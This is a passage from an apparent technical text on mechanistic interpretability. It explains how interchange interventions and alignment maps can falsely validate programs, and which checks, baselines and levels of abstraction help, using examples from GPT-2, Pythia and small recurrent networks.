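Of the programs tested, Up-Down best describes recurrent networks trained with separate response tokens, if variables must lie at right angles. The description is approximate and less reliable for large numbers. Under a linear map, Up-Up fits the GRUs nearly as well, and on the Same-Object variant the results do not favour either program. Neither program describes the two-layer transformers, which recompute the count at every step, as Context Distributed does. The evidence that they also add up token values, as in that program, is strongest for networks without positional encodings and for those trained on sequences where positions do not reveal the answer.

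IIA from learned maps could not have settled these questions alone. The argument that transformers don't keep a running count depends on where their architecture lets information travel, and distinguishing a sum from a positional shortcut required changing the task. The choice between Up-Down and Up-Up in the GRUs depends on how flexible the map is allowed to be. Allowing more flexibility would not help, because *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* reports that sufficiently complex non-linear maps reach near-perfect IIA even on language models with random weights.

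## Ruling out matches that almost any program would pass

A network with random weights hasn't learned the program, so if it reaches an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) near 100%, the test must be too easy, most likely because the alignment map is too flexible. Philosophers faced the same problem decades ago, when they asked what it takes for a physical object to carry out a computation.

### An old objection

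An early definition said that an object implements a program if we can map its states onto the program's states so that the two change in step. Geiger and colleagues recount how Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) criticized such loose definitions for making implementation trivial. For example, on the input 1 0 1, the odd-or-even program's variable *odd* is false, true, true and false in turn. A rock warming in the sun might go from 20 to 21, 22 and 23 degrees. If we label 20 and 23 "false" and the other two "true", the rock goes through the program's states in the right order. With other labels, it would match some other program.

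David Chalmers replied that the object must have a separate part for each component of the program, and that the causal relations among those parts must match the program's. The rock fails this standard. If the input had been 1 1 1, the program would have ended on true, but the rock would have warmed up just the same and ended on a temperature labelled "false". Interchange interventions apply Chalmers's standard by checking what would have happened if one part had held a different value.

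Sutter, Minder, Hofmann and Pimentel prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that almost any program can meet even this requirement if the alignment map can be any invertible function.

### Why any program can pass

The theorem has five assumptions:

1. One can list the possible inputs one by one, as with all sentences or all digital images of a given size.
2. Different inputs give different hidden states at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
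3. At every layer, each possible answer has some hidden state that makes the network give that answer.
4. The network is wide and deep enough to give every program variable its own neuron, in an order that respects the program's steps, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, for any program that solves the task, there is an alignment map with which every interchange intervention gives the program's answer.

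The counting task illustrates the idea of the proof. Suppose the base run has 3 demonstration tokens and 1 response, and the source run has 7 and 2. Each hidden state that the network reaches gets its own number, say 31 for the base state and 72 for the source state. The alignment map writes this number into every coordinate, so the two states become (31, 31) and (72, 72). The first coordinate belongs to the program's variable, and the second is spare.

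1. Swapping the first coordinate gives (72, 31).
2. No ordinary run produces two different numbers, so the map is still free to turn (72, 31) back into any unused hidden state.
3. To match Demo Count in the Up-Up program, choose a hidden state from which the network gives 7 − 1 = 6 more responses.
4. To match Count in Up-Down, choose one from which it gives 5.

An absurd program can pass in the same way. Suppose a program behaves like Up-Up but gives 20 more responses whenever its Demo Count disagrees with the tokens it has read. It is right on every ordinary input, and the map makes the network match it by turning (72, 31) into a hidden state that leads to 20 responses. There is always an unused state for the map to use, because the combinations can be listed one by one, while a continuum of hidden states leads to any given answer.

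In this construction, the map carries out the program's computation. The pair (72, 31) identifies both runs, so the map can use it to calculate what any program would predict. The network only has to turn the state the map chooses into an output.

The second assumption means the theorem would not apply to a network that stored only Count and Phase, since no map can recover Demo Count from those two. Real networks rarely store so little. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly gives different inputs different hidden states, if we ignore computer rounding. They also ran 1,280,000 random inputs through a small trained network, repeated this ten times, and never found two inputs with the same hidden state.

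The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone can learn it from a limited number of examples or that a learned map will work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting, since it needs perfect information about the network and its states.

### What happened when researchers trained such maps

Sutter and colleagues therefore tested how well ordinary training could learn non-linear maps. They used reversible networks, which split the state in two and add to each part a learned function of the other. Subtracting the same amounts in reverse order undoes the map. They trained these maps the same way distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a rotation.

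In the first task, the same-or-different task, each object was a list of four random numbers. With a linear map, the IIA of the program that first compares each pair was much lower in the network's third layer than in its first, as in the original DAS experiments. With a more flexible, non-linear map, the IIA was close to perfect in all three layers, so it no longer gave evidence about where the network holds its variables. Even on a network with random weights, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

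The second task used Pythia, a family of language models with public copies from many stages of training. A typical prompt is "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", and the right continuation is "Juana". The program has one true-or-false variable, which records which of the two names starts the second sentence. Non-linear maps reached 100% on randomly initialised models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million weights. The two smallest models still couldn't do the task after full training. The program fitted them too, but less well than it had fitted their random versions.

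The theorem doesn't cover these untrained models, because they don't solve the task. But its proof suggests why they can pass. The swap in each trial can create a new combination of coordinates, and the map can send this combination to a state that gives the program's answer, almost regardless of what the network would have answered on its own.

The exception was a program that copies the first object into its inner variable and computes the answer from that copy and the other three objects. Its IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map, even though a perfect map should exist according to the theorem. The non-linear map could memorise a small training set but lacked the capacity for the general rule. It exceeded 99% on its training examples when there were 1,000 of them, but didn't exceed 55% when there were 1,280,000.

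The distances between hidden states help explain this. In the third layer, the closest pairs of states that agreed on both comparisons were about 0.0003 apart, while the closest pairs that disagreed were about 0.015 apart, or 45 times as far. For the raw inputs the ratio was only about 2. The hidden states still encoded which object came first, but the network had made those differences tiny because they were no longer needed.

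Discussing the theorem, Geiger and colleagues write that Sutter and colleagues found the maps very hard to identify, and that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn them. This is true only for the program that copies the first object. The maps for the other programs were learnable and worked on held-out data.

### Restricting the maps

The simplest remedy is to allow only rotations or other linear maps, which can't perform the lookup in the proof. The best evidence for this comes from a task in which Sutter and colleagues knew which program a network followed. The input has three pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if the second pair matches and at least one of the other two pairs also matches. They wrote two programs for it:

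- And-Or-And stores whether the first and second pairs both match, and whether the second and third pairs both match. It answers "true" if either holds.
- And-Or stores whether the second pair matches, and whether at least one of the others does. It answers "true" if both hold.

They used interchange intervention training to make one network follow And-Or-And and another follow And-Or. They then froze each network and searched it for both programs. From the second layer on, where they had put the variables, the results were roughly as follows.

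| Program the network was trained to follow | Map | IIA for that program | IIA for the other program |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | Linear | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| And-Or | Linear | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Either | Non-linear | Nearly 1.00 | Nearly 1.00 |

Linear maps identified the right program both times, and non-linear maps did not. But the test favours linear maps, because training had placed each variable in its own fixed neurons. It shows that linear maps work when a network stores its variables linearly, but researchers dispute whether ordinary networks do so.

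Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks to repeat a sequence of symbols and found what they call "onion" representations. As Geiger and colleagues describe them, each symbol has its own direction in the hidden state, and its position in the sequence determines the order of magnitude of its contribution along that direction. Suppose a symbol in first position adds 1 along its direction and a symbol in second position adds 0.1. If we write the value along A's direction first and B's second, the sequence A B gives the state (1, 0.1), B A gives (0.1, 1) and A A gives (1.1, 0).

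Replacing only the second symbol of A B with an A means moving the state to (1.1, 0). Changing the first symbol from A to B moves the state by (−1, 1), and changing the second from A to B moves it by (−0.1, 0.1). Both changes lie on the same line, so a linear swap can't carry over one without the other. A non-linear map can separate them by treating the digits before and after the decimal point separately. A researcher who allowed only linear maps would wrongly conclude that this network has no variable for the second symbol.

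It's unclear how often this happens in large models. Geiger and colleagues write that nobody has yet found a program variable with non-linear storage in a pretrained large language model. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies as evidence against linear storage, including one in which a language model arranges the days of the week in a circle. Part of this disagreement is over what counts as linear storage. A circle lies in a plane, which is a two-dimensional subspace, so researchers can isolate the plane with a rotation and swap the day as a whole. The onion is a more serious counterexample because no subspace contains one position without the others.

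The non-linear representation dilemma is that allowing only linear maps may miss variables the network uses, while allowing every map lets every program pass. Sutter and colleagues know of no principle for choosing how many maps to allow between these extremes, and recommend deciding case by case. Even with only linear maps, we can't always choose between programs, since linear maps fit both Up-Down and Up-Up to the same counting networks.

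### Requiring the match to hold for new inputs

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They count such matches as implementation in a minimal sense, as with the circuit in which nothing used D1, because the map gives perfect control over the network in the program's terms. But they don't always consider these matches good explanations.

The map in the proof gives less control over the network than it seems to. To build it, one must already know what the program predicts for each combination and find a hidden state that makes the network output that prediction. Anyone who can do this could get the same result by overwriting the output.

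Their case about explanation is stronger. Researchers see only a small sample of what a network does, they may want to know how it will behave after further training, and most tasks have no fixed list of inputs. A good explanation should therefore predict behaviour beyond the cases that produced it. Suppose a child can do the same-or-different task with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. If the child compares the items within each pair and then compares the results, and can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, they should succeed when arrows replace the faces. If they fail, they never had a general variable for "the second pair is the same". Geiger and colleagues also cite Huang and colleagues (2025), where variables located with linear maps helped predict how language models behave on altered versions of a task.

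Sutter and colleagues ran a test of this kind on the 410-million-weight Pythia model. In their main experiment, the training and test data used the same names but had no sentences in common. When they tested with entirely different names, the map no longer worked on the model with random weights. On the fully trained model, the non-linear map still reached 100% and the linear map scored fairly high. The perfect score on the random model had therefore depended on using the same names in training and testing.

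Testing on new inputs can detect a map that has memorised its answers, but a match can still be empty if the map has learned the task itself. In the same-or-different task, the test data were freshly drawn random numbers, so memorisation can't explain why a network with random weights still scored over 80%. More likely, the hidden state kept enough of the input for the map to learn to compare the objects.

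### Comparing with networks and programs that should fail

Running the same search on a network with random weights can reveal when the map itself has learned the task. On Pythia with familiar names, the random and trained models both scored 100% with non-linear maps, so that score gives no evidence about what the model learned in training. With new names, their scores clearly differed, so that result is informative. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) warn more generally in *Position* that if researchers don't state precisely what they want to measure, structure no better than a random baseline can do well even on a well-designed score. This is a known risk whenever researchers test many hypotheses on high-dimensional data.

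A random network is an imperfect baseline for a trained one. The two smallest Pythia models were harder to match after training than before, possibly because training had concentrated their hidden states in fewer directions. For such a model, the random baseline overstates how much the map can achieve independently of what the model learned in training.

Control tasks keep the trained network but change what the map has to learn. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced them for probes, testing how well the same probe could learn arbitrary labels. Such labels have no pattern, so a probe can only score highly by memorising them. *CausalGym* (Arora et al., 2024) applied the idea to causal abstraction. On the counting task, one could assign a random number of responses to each pair of base and source states and train a map to produce those numbers. A map that succeeds has enough capacity to memorise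 the real targets too. The map for the copying program reached 99% on 1,000 examples but only 55% on the full set, so the result depends on how many pairs the map has to fit.

A third comparison uses a program that we know the network doesn't follow. In networks trained to follow And-Or-And or And-Or, the wrong program still reached an IIA of 0.75 and 0.65 with a linear map. A true program therefore has to score clearly higher than these, even though 0.75 would look respectable in a paper that tested only one program.

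### Reporting accuracy against complexity

Researchers can also report the IIA for a series of maps, from the simplest to the most complex. Sutter and colleagues did this for the 410-million-weight Pythia model at different stages of training. The model began to learn the task around step 3,000.

With an eight-layer reversible network as the map, the IIA was nearly perfect at every stage of training, including the random start. The result was almost the same with four layers, apart from a dip at step 1,000. With one or two layers, the IIA became perfect only as training went on. With a linear map, it followed the model's own accuracy most closely and was nearly perfect only in the fully trained model.

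The complex map's scores alone would suggest that training made no difference. The whole series shows that training did change the network, by making the variable easier to extract. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to think the variable is stored linearly, but that they can't justify this formally. Their linear maps sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may partly learn the task.

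Researchers working on probes had the same debate a few years earlier. A complex probe can memorise its answers, while a simple one may miss information that is there. They proposed several ways to weigh accuracy against complexity, such as counting the bits needed to describe the probe and its errors, but never agreed on one. A curve of IIA against complexity lets readers see how much a conclusion depends on the complexity limit the researchers chose, but it doesn't establish what that limit should be.

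### Subspaces that work through an idle pathway

Even a rotation can give a misleading match. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov et al., 2024) showed that swapping a subspace can change a model's behaviour by activating a parallel pathway rather than by controlling the intended feature.

A network with three neurons shows how this can happen. The first neuron holds Count but has no effect on the output. The second is always 0 in ordinary runs, but changing it would change the output. The third also holds Count, and it determines the output. The number of responses still to come is the third neuron's value plus twice the second's.

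Suppose Count is 2 in the base run and 5 in the source run. Besides the single neurons, the experimenter tries a coordinate along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, halfway between the first neuron and the second. Its value is 1.41 in the base run and 3.54 in the source run, so swapping it adds 1.5 to each of those neurons.

| State | First neuron | Second neuron | Third neuron | Responses still to come |
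|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Source | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base with the source's first neuron | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Base with the source's second neuron | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Base with the source's third neuron | 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base with the source's halfway coordinate | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 5 |

The halfway coordinate and the third neuron both pass for every pair of counts, so DAS gives no basis for choosing between them. However, the network never uses the halfway coordinate in ordinary runs. The first neuron carries the information about Count and the second influences the output, but only the experimenter's swap connects them.

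We can detect the problem here by splitting the direction into a part that affects the output and a part that doesn't. If we swap only the part that affects the output, we swap only the second neuron, which changes nothing. The third neuron passes the same check because it both holds the count and affects the output.

Wu and colleagues, several of whom helped develop DAS, replied to Makelov and colleagues in 2024. As Sutter and colleagues summarise the reply, it argued that these illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating a subspace rather than a basic flaw in the method, and that whether something counts as an illusion depends on one's definition of causality. The three-neuron network supports the second point, because an experimenter can set the number of responses through the halfway coordinate even though the network doesn't use that coordinate to count. Since a program is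 supposed to describe what training produced, it needs evidence of how the network itself counts, and IIA alone doesn't provide that.

### Several explanations of one network

The three-neuron network also has more than one location that looks correct for a single variable. A coordinate along a unit direction (*a*, *b*, *c*) passes every swap of Count if (2*b* + *c*)(*a* + *c*) = 1. The third neuron and the halfway direction both satisfy this equation, as do infinitely many directions between them. Each is a different candidate location for the count, and all have an IIA of 100%.

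According to Sutter and colleagues, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) found that one network can match several programs and that one program can match several subspaces of the same network.

The programs in question may be incompatible, as And-Or-And and And-Or show. Suppose only the first pair matches in the base, and only the second pair matches in the source. In And-Or, swapping in "the second pair matches" from the source changes the answer from "false" to "true", because the first pair already matches in the base. In And-Or-And, both stored values are "false" in the base and in the source, so no swap between these inputs can change the answer. Yet with non-linear maps, both programs had an IIA of nearly 100% on the same network, and here we know which of the two Sutter and colleagues had trained it to follow.

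Joshi and colleagues suggest that researchers should claim only what their experiments can distinguish. They use the comparison of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. In their terms, evidence supports a class of explanations that no experiment has yet distinguished, and a new kind of experiment may split that class. Adding void tokens was such an experiment for the counting transformers, because it distinguished adding up tokens from using their positions.

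### Checks to make before believing a high score

1. Decide which maps to allow before running the search, and give a reason for the choice. Choosing the map after seeing the scores makes it easy to favour a preferred program.
2. Work out what a location that the network ignores would score, and report the trials whose answer should change separately.
3. Train the same kind of map, with the same amount of data, on several networks with random weights. If they score about as high as the trained network, the match says nothing about what training produced.
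4. Test a program that solves the task but that the network is known not to follow. If no such program is at hand, train a second network to follow a rival program and search it for the first. A true match should score clearly higher than these.
5. Train the map on arbitrary targets to see how much it can memorise. If it can fit them, use a simpler map or more data.
6. Test the map, without retraining it, on values it has never met. On the counting task, this could mean leaving every swap that involves a count of 4, 9, 14 or 17 out of the map's training. Repeat the test on the random networks, because a map that has learned the task itself can also pass.
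7. Report the scores of simpler and more complex maps. If the program fits only with the most complex one, the map may be doing the program's work.
8. Split the subspace into the part that the rest of the network responds to and the part that it ignores. If the first part doesn't vary with the variable in ordinary runs, the swap is working through an idle pathway.
9. Look for other subspaces and rival programs that pass all of these checks, and report every one that does.

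## Choosing how much detail the program should contain

Several programs may pass all of these checks on the same network and differ only in their level of abstraction, which is how many distinctions they keep between internal states and steps. These checks aren't enough to choose a level, because the most and least detailed programs both pass every interchange intervention without explaining anything.

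### Two programs that always pass

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to add three numbers, *X*, *Y* and *Z*, each from 1 to 10. One of their candidate programs stores the total *X* + *Y* + *Z* in a single inner variable and outputs it. This program only restates the task, and they call it the trivial model. It reached an IIA of 100% at every layer, even the early ones, where other swaps showed that GPT-2 still held the three numbers separately. The swapped subspace had 256 dimensions, enough to carry all three numbers at once, and copying all three gives the source's total whether or not GPT-2 has added anything yet.

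At the other extreme, a program could have one variable for every activation in GPT-2 Small and use the model's own weights in its rules. This program would also pass every swap, but it would be as hard to understand as the model.

The neuroscientist David Marr (1982) distinguished three levels at which one can describe an information-processing system: what it computes, which algorithm it uses, and how its physical parts carry out the algorithm. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues place mechanistic interpretability at the algorithmic level, but algorithms can still vary widely in how much detail they specify. In their work on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues give the example of stochastic gradient descent, a general algorithm for training networks. Adam is a more specific version of it, and running Adam requires choosing further details, such as the learning rate.

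### Merging too much and merging too little

A researcher makes a program coarser by dropping variables, grouping them, or merging several values into one. Merging values is safe only if the rest of the network responds to them in the same way. An example in *Causal Abstraction* shows how easily this can go wrong. A small network computes the larger of two positive numbers with three hidden units:

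*y*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂), *y*₂ = ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁), *y*₃ = *x*₁ + *x*₂

The output is half the sum of the three units. For the input 3, 5, the units hold 0, 2 and 8, and the output is 5.

Geiger and colleagues drop the third unit, group the other two, and merge the group's values into one true-or-false variable that records whether *x*₁ is at least as large as *x*₂. The program outputs *x*₁ if the variable is true and *x*₂ if it is false. They present this program as an abstraction of the network. It gives the right answer for every input but fails under interchange interventions. For example, when the base is (3, 5) and the source is (9, 2), the swap changes the program's variable from false to true, so the program outputs the base's first number, 3. In the network, the swap changes the first two units from 0 and 2 to 7 and 0, so the output is (7 + 0 + 8)/2 = 7.5.

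The merged variable records which number is larger but not by how much. The network's output depends on the size of the difference but not its direction, since the inputs (7, 0) and (0, 7) give the same output. A program that matches the network needs a variable for |*x*₁ − *x*₂| and outputs (|*x*₁ − *x*₂| + *x*₁ + *x*₂)/2.

Merging too little causes a different problem. Geiger and colleagues cite the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. Saying that it pecked because the target was crimson wrongly suggests that it would have ignored a scarlet one. IIA does not detect this error. A program with a variable for the exact shade would pass even if the bird's brain registered only "red" and "not red", because it would still predict every peck correctly, including when crimson is swapped for scarlet.

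### Criteria for choosing a level

Since IIA alone can't determine the level, researchers have to weigh it against other criteria, each of which can also mislead.

| Criterion | Test | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness under intervention | Swap each variable and measure the IIA. | A program that only restates the task scores 100%. |
| Coverage | Measure the share of inputs on which the program holds. | A group of inputs can look well explained because swaps within it should change nothing. |
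| Simplicity | Remove a variable, a value or an exception and see whether any prediction changes. | Restating the task is simplest of all, and training need not produce a simple procedure. |
| Prediction on new inputs | Predict the output for inputs that played no part in finding the program or its alignment map. | The new inputs may be too similar to the old ones. |
| Control | Set a variable to a chosen value and see whether the output follows. | Overwriting the output gives perfect control and explains nothing. |
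| Fit to the architecture | Check whether the necessary information can reach the proposed location. | Many programs may fit the same architecture. |

Faithfulness and informativeness conflict most directly because, as with causal scrubbing, a more detailed explanation has more chances to fail.

Control and prediction can also favour different programs. In the earlier study, Alpaca had to judge whether a price lies between two bounds. Geiger and colleagues point to later work in which Huang and colleagues changed the prices to Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. A subspace fitted to the original prompts might give complete control over the model's answers to those prompts without helping to predict its answers about prices in lira. To predict those answers, a researcher needs a variable that the model also uses for the new currency.

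Simplicity and predictive accuracy more often go together. Geiger and colleagues argue that a short description of a task may resemble the solution a good learner finds, because both people and neural networks tend to compress their data as they learn. They also mention suggestive evidence that networks begin to generalise around the time an algorithm replaces memorised answers in their hidden layers. A simple program can still fail to predict the network's mistakes, so it may have a lower IIA than a complicated one even if it predicts the network's outputs on new inputs well on average.

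The adding task illustrates how a program can fit the model's architecture. Among the programs with a partial sum, the one that first adds *X* and *Y* had the highest IIA. Pîslar and colleagues attribute this to GPT-2's attention, which cannot draw on later tokens. At *Y*'s position, the model can compute *X* + *Y* but not a sum that includes *Z*. From *Z*'s position onwards, it can compute all three partial sums, so the architecture makes *X* + *Y* more likely without excluding the others.

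### Finding a missing variable by sorting the inputs

An IIA of 0.78 could mean that a program is roughly right for all inputs, or that it is exactly right for some and wrong for others. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li Puyin, Tan and colleagues (May 2026) tell these cases apart by sorting the inputs according to which swaps succeed.

They demonstrate the method on GPT-2 Small, which they fine-tuned on a logic task with six symbols, *t*₀ to *t*₅. The answer depends on three conditions:

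- *o*₁ is true if *t*₂ and *t*₄ differ.
- *o*₂ is true if *t*₀ and *t*₅ differ.
- *o*₃ is true if *t*₁ and *t*₃ are the same.

The answer, *o*₅, is (*o*₁ and *o*₂) or *o*₃. The model reached 99.7% accuracy on test inputs. It learned only from inputs and answers, so it could equally have learned to compute (*o*₁ or *o*₃) and (*o*₂ or *o*₃), which always gives the same result.

The method has four steps.

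1. Keep only the inputs that the model answers correctly, so that its own mistakes don't count against the program.
2. Choose a program and search for its variables. Li Puyin and colleagues began with a program whose only variable is the final answer, *o*₅. DAS found it almost perfectly at the end of the prompt, but it also found a direction at position 77, in layer 7, with an IIA of about 0.78.
3. Test every pair in a sample of inputs, using each input once as the base and once as the source. Link two inputs if both swaps give the program's answer, and look for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked. Finding the largest such group exactly takes too much computation, so they grow groups one input at a time, starting from each of the ten inputs with the most links.
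4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to, and use it to work out what the groups have in common.

At position 77, this gave two groups, one where "*o*₁ and *o*₂" was always false and one where it was always true. Swaps within each group usually succeeded, but swaps between them often failed. The program was therefore missing a variable for "*o*₁ and *o*₂", which the paper calls *o*₄.

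A calculation not in the paper shows why a site like this would score about 0.8. It assumes that the three conditions are independent, each is true half the time, and the site holds only *o*₃. After a swap, the network combines the base's *o*₄ with the source's *o*₃, but the one-variable program predicts the source's whole answer.

| Base's *o*₄ | Source's *o*₄ | Share of trials | Program's answer | Network's answer | Share that match |
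|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | 9/16 | Source's *o*₃ | Source's *o*₃ | All |
| True | True | 1/16 | True | True | All |
| False | True | 3/16 | True | Source's *o*₃ | Half |
| True | False | 3/16 | Source's *o*₃ | True | Half |

The total is 13/16, or 0.8125, close to the measured 0.78. A site that the network did not use would score only 0.53. All the mismatches occur between inputs with different values of *o*₄, so sorting the inputs reveals that variable.

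Successful swaps are stronger evidence in the group where the answer depends on *o*₃ than in the group where *o*₄ is true. In that second group the answer is always true, so swaps should change nothing and would succeed even at a site the network ignores.

The order of the prompt supports the same conclusion. Each prompt has five solved examples, followed by the six symbols, separated by commas, and an equals sign. If every symbol, comma, answer and line break is one token, and numbering starts at 0, position 77 is the comma after *t*₃. By then the model has read *t*₁ and *t*₃, so it can compute *o*₃. It has not read *t*₄ or *t*₅, so it cannot compute *o*₁, *o*₂ or, in general, the final answer. Checking against the architecture would therefore have ruled out position 77 as a location for *o*₅ before any search.

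Li Puyin and colleagues then added *o*₄ to the program and repeated the procedure. DAS located *o*₄ almost perfectly at position 81, in layer 7, and less well at position 78, in layer 5. Sorting the inputs at position 78 again gave two groups, and *o*₁ was always false in one of them. The researchers concluded that the model computes *o*₄ from *o*₁ and *o*₂ and then combines it with *o*₃, as in the intended formula.

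This second sorting is weaker evidence than the first. If *o*₁ is false, *o*₄ is false too, so swaps within that group should change nothing. A separate search gives better support by locating *o*₁ itself at position 78, in layer 5. By the same count of tokens, position 78 is where the model reads *t*₄ and can first compare it with *t*₂.

The researchers had designed the task and already knew the three conditions they used to describe the groups, although the paper describes the procedure as recovering the program from scratch. They also trained classifiers on features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents activations with many features, only a few of which are active at once. These classifiers mostly agreed with those using the known conditions. On an unfamiliar task, someone would still have to recognise what the features or the inputs in a group have in common. Li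 Puyin and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a task and a candidate program to start from, and that they tested it mainly on programs with one variable.

### When a program holds for only some inputs

The same paper applies the method to two tasks pretrained language models can already do. In the first, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct reads ten sentences such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answers who filled a particular container. The program is the positional one from *Mixing Mechanisms*, which stores the relevant sentence's position in the list. Li Puyin and colleagues swapped the model's whole layer 15 state at the last token, using 512 prompts the model had answered correctly. Both swaps succeeded for only 24% of the pairs.

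Sorting the inputs showed that the program worked mainly when the question was about one of the first three sentences or the last one, and usually failed for the six in between. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had already found this pattern by plotting accuracy for each position. Sorting revealed it without anyone choosing position as the property to examine, although the researchers used position to interpret the groups.

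They then used classifiers to select new prompts for which the program should hold. Selecting by position alone gave an IIA of 90%, and both swaps succeeded for 81% of pairs. Selecting by sparse autoencoder features raised these figures to 98% and 97%. The model's internal state therefore seems to contain information, beyond position, about when the program will hold. A full comparison would need the number of prompts each classifier selected, because it's easier to reach a high IIA by selecting fewer.

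In the other task, Li Puyin and colleagues used the RAVEL benchmark to look for a variable in Llama-3.1-8B that holds a city's language. They used a version of DAS to train a subspace so that swapping it would change the city's language but leave other attributes, such as its country and time zone, unchanged. On held-out data, the IIA was only 14.3%, and both swaps succeeded for about 10% of pairs.

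The sorting produced a group of English-speaking cities, a group of Spanish-speaking cities and a remainder. The IIA was about 98% within each of the first two groups and very low in the remainder. Li Puyin and colleagues conclude that the subspace separates a few large language clusters but doesn't represent language in general.

The results could also mean that the subspace hardly affects the answer. If the base and source cities are both English-speaking, the answer should stay "English", so an intervention on a subspace with no effect would still pass. It would fail whenever the two languages differ. This would produce much the same groups, so the 98% is not evidence that the program works for English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities. The list task is less affected by this problem because its group of successful inputs includes four positions, and swaps between them should change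 the answer.

### Using different programs for different inputs

If one program holds for only some inputs, another may hold for the rest. Pîslar and colleagues developed a way to combine such programs. In their adding model, the three numbers were separate up to layer 4, and the model had the complete total by layer 11. Between those layers, every informative program was only partly accurate. They suggest that the model moves from one stage to the next gradually, so a given layer may hold different quantities for different inputs.

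A combined program assigns each input to one of several simpler programs. For example, one combined program adds *X* and *Y* first when *X* is at most 3, adds *Y* and *Z* first when *X* is between 4 and 6, and computes the total directly when *X* is greater than 6. Only the assigned program's variables receive values.

They measure coverage, which they call strength, as the share of inputs assigned to something other than the trivial model:

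strength = 1 − (inputs assigned to the trivial model) / (all inputs)

If 800 of the 1,000 possible sums have an informative program, the strength is 0.8. Assigning every input to the trivial model gives an IIA of 100% but a strength of 0, while assigning every input to one informative program raises the strength to 1 and usually lowers the IIA.

To choose a point between these, the researcher sets a minimum IIA, such as 95%. For each program, an algorithm ranks the inputs by how well their swaps succeed and adds them to a group one by one as long as the average stays above the minimum. The program with the largest group keeps its inputs, and the algorithm repeats this with the remaining inputs. Inputs that no program can explain go to the trivial model. This is less strict than the BERT study by Geiger and colleagues, which required every swap within a set to succeed.

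At layer 7 of the adding model, combined programs covered more inputs than their component programs when the minimum IIA was between 90% and 100%. At 80%, the advantage disappeared.

The second task was to evaluate 64 logical expressions such as "not ((not *X*) and *Y*)". One way is to work out the part in brackets first and then apply the outer "not". Another is to move the outer "not" inside by De Morgan's laws, which turns this example into "*X* or (not *Y*)". Pîslar and colleagues wrote programs for the intermediate results of both approaches and tested them at layer 10. When they required an IIA of 100%, the single programs covered at most about half of the inputs, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. When they required 80%, every single program and every combination covered all the inputs.

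These gains are smaller than they appear, because the IIA counts only swaps between inputs assigned to the same program. Suppose one program covers half of the inputs and a second covers another quarter. Together they cover 75% of the inputs but only 31% of the possible pairs (0.5² + 0.25²), because the combined program doesn't predict the results of swaps between the two groups. The first program alone covers 25% of the pairs.

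The algorithm also assigns inputs to programs based on the results of their swaps. It produces a list of inputs for each program, but no rule like "*X* is at most 3" that would explain the assignment or extend it to a new input. The classifier in *Bucketing the Good Apples* is one way to supply and test such a rule.

### Exceptions as errors or as part of the program

Suppose a network does the same-or-different task with handwritten digits and makes one kind of mistake. Whenever the second pair consists of a 3 and an 8, it answers as if the two digits were the same. A researcher could describe this network with either of two rules for B2, the variable that compares the second pair:

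```
simple:  B2 ← 1 if the digits are the same, otherwise 0
exact:   B2 ← 1 if the digits are the same,
              or if one is 3 and the other is 8, otherwise 0
```

If the digits are random, 2 of the 100 possible second pairs are affected. Swapping B2 therefore gives an IIA of 98% for the simple program and 100% for the exact one.

As in the earlier discussion of approximate matches, only the simple program lets us explain the mistake as a misrepresentation of the pair. Geiger and colleagues count part of a system as representing a property if the part carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the part can misrepresent the property.

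Interchange interventions can test whether the network misrepresents 3 and 8 as matching. The experimenter first copies B2's activations from a run where the second pair is 3 and 8 into runs on other inputs. If the network then behaves as though the second pairs in those inputs matched, the activations represent "same". The experimenter also copies B2's activations from a run with 3 and 5 into the run with 3 and 8. If this corrects the answer, the later steps work properly and the fault lies in how the network compares the digits.

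Geiger and colleagues suggest two further possible reasons to prefer the simple program. If a larger system treats the wrong answers as errors and corrects them, the simple program describes the behaviour the network is moving towards. Simpler programs may also lead to better predictions in general. Neither reason helps with a network that has a stable fault and will receive no more training.

The exact program is more useful to someone who has to rely on such a network because it predicts when the network will fail. Muratore and Mathis's results on school science questions support this, since training on the model's own answers captured its mistakes better.

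A researcher who treats every mismatch as an error can protect any program from refutation. Calling a mismatch an error therefore requires separate evidence, such as the two swaps above.

But the exact program can become uninformative too. If the researcher adds each exception after observing it, the program will fit the observed cases but predict nothing about the others, and with enough exceptions it will become a table of inputs and outputs. The exception for 3 and 8, for example, gives no reason to expect trouble with 1 and 7.

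A general rule that produces the exceptions may be a better alternative. For example, the network might treat two digits as the same whenever their shapes overlap by more than a certain amount. This rule predicts which other pairs the network will confuse, and new examples can refute it. A general rule is also needed for the counting networks whose swaps became less reliable as the numbers grew, because a list of separate errors would not show that trend. If the mistakes show no pattern, it makes more sense to keep the simple program and report the mistakes alongside it.

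### When to split, merge or restrict

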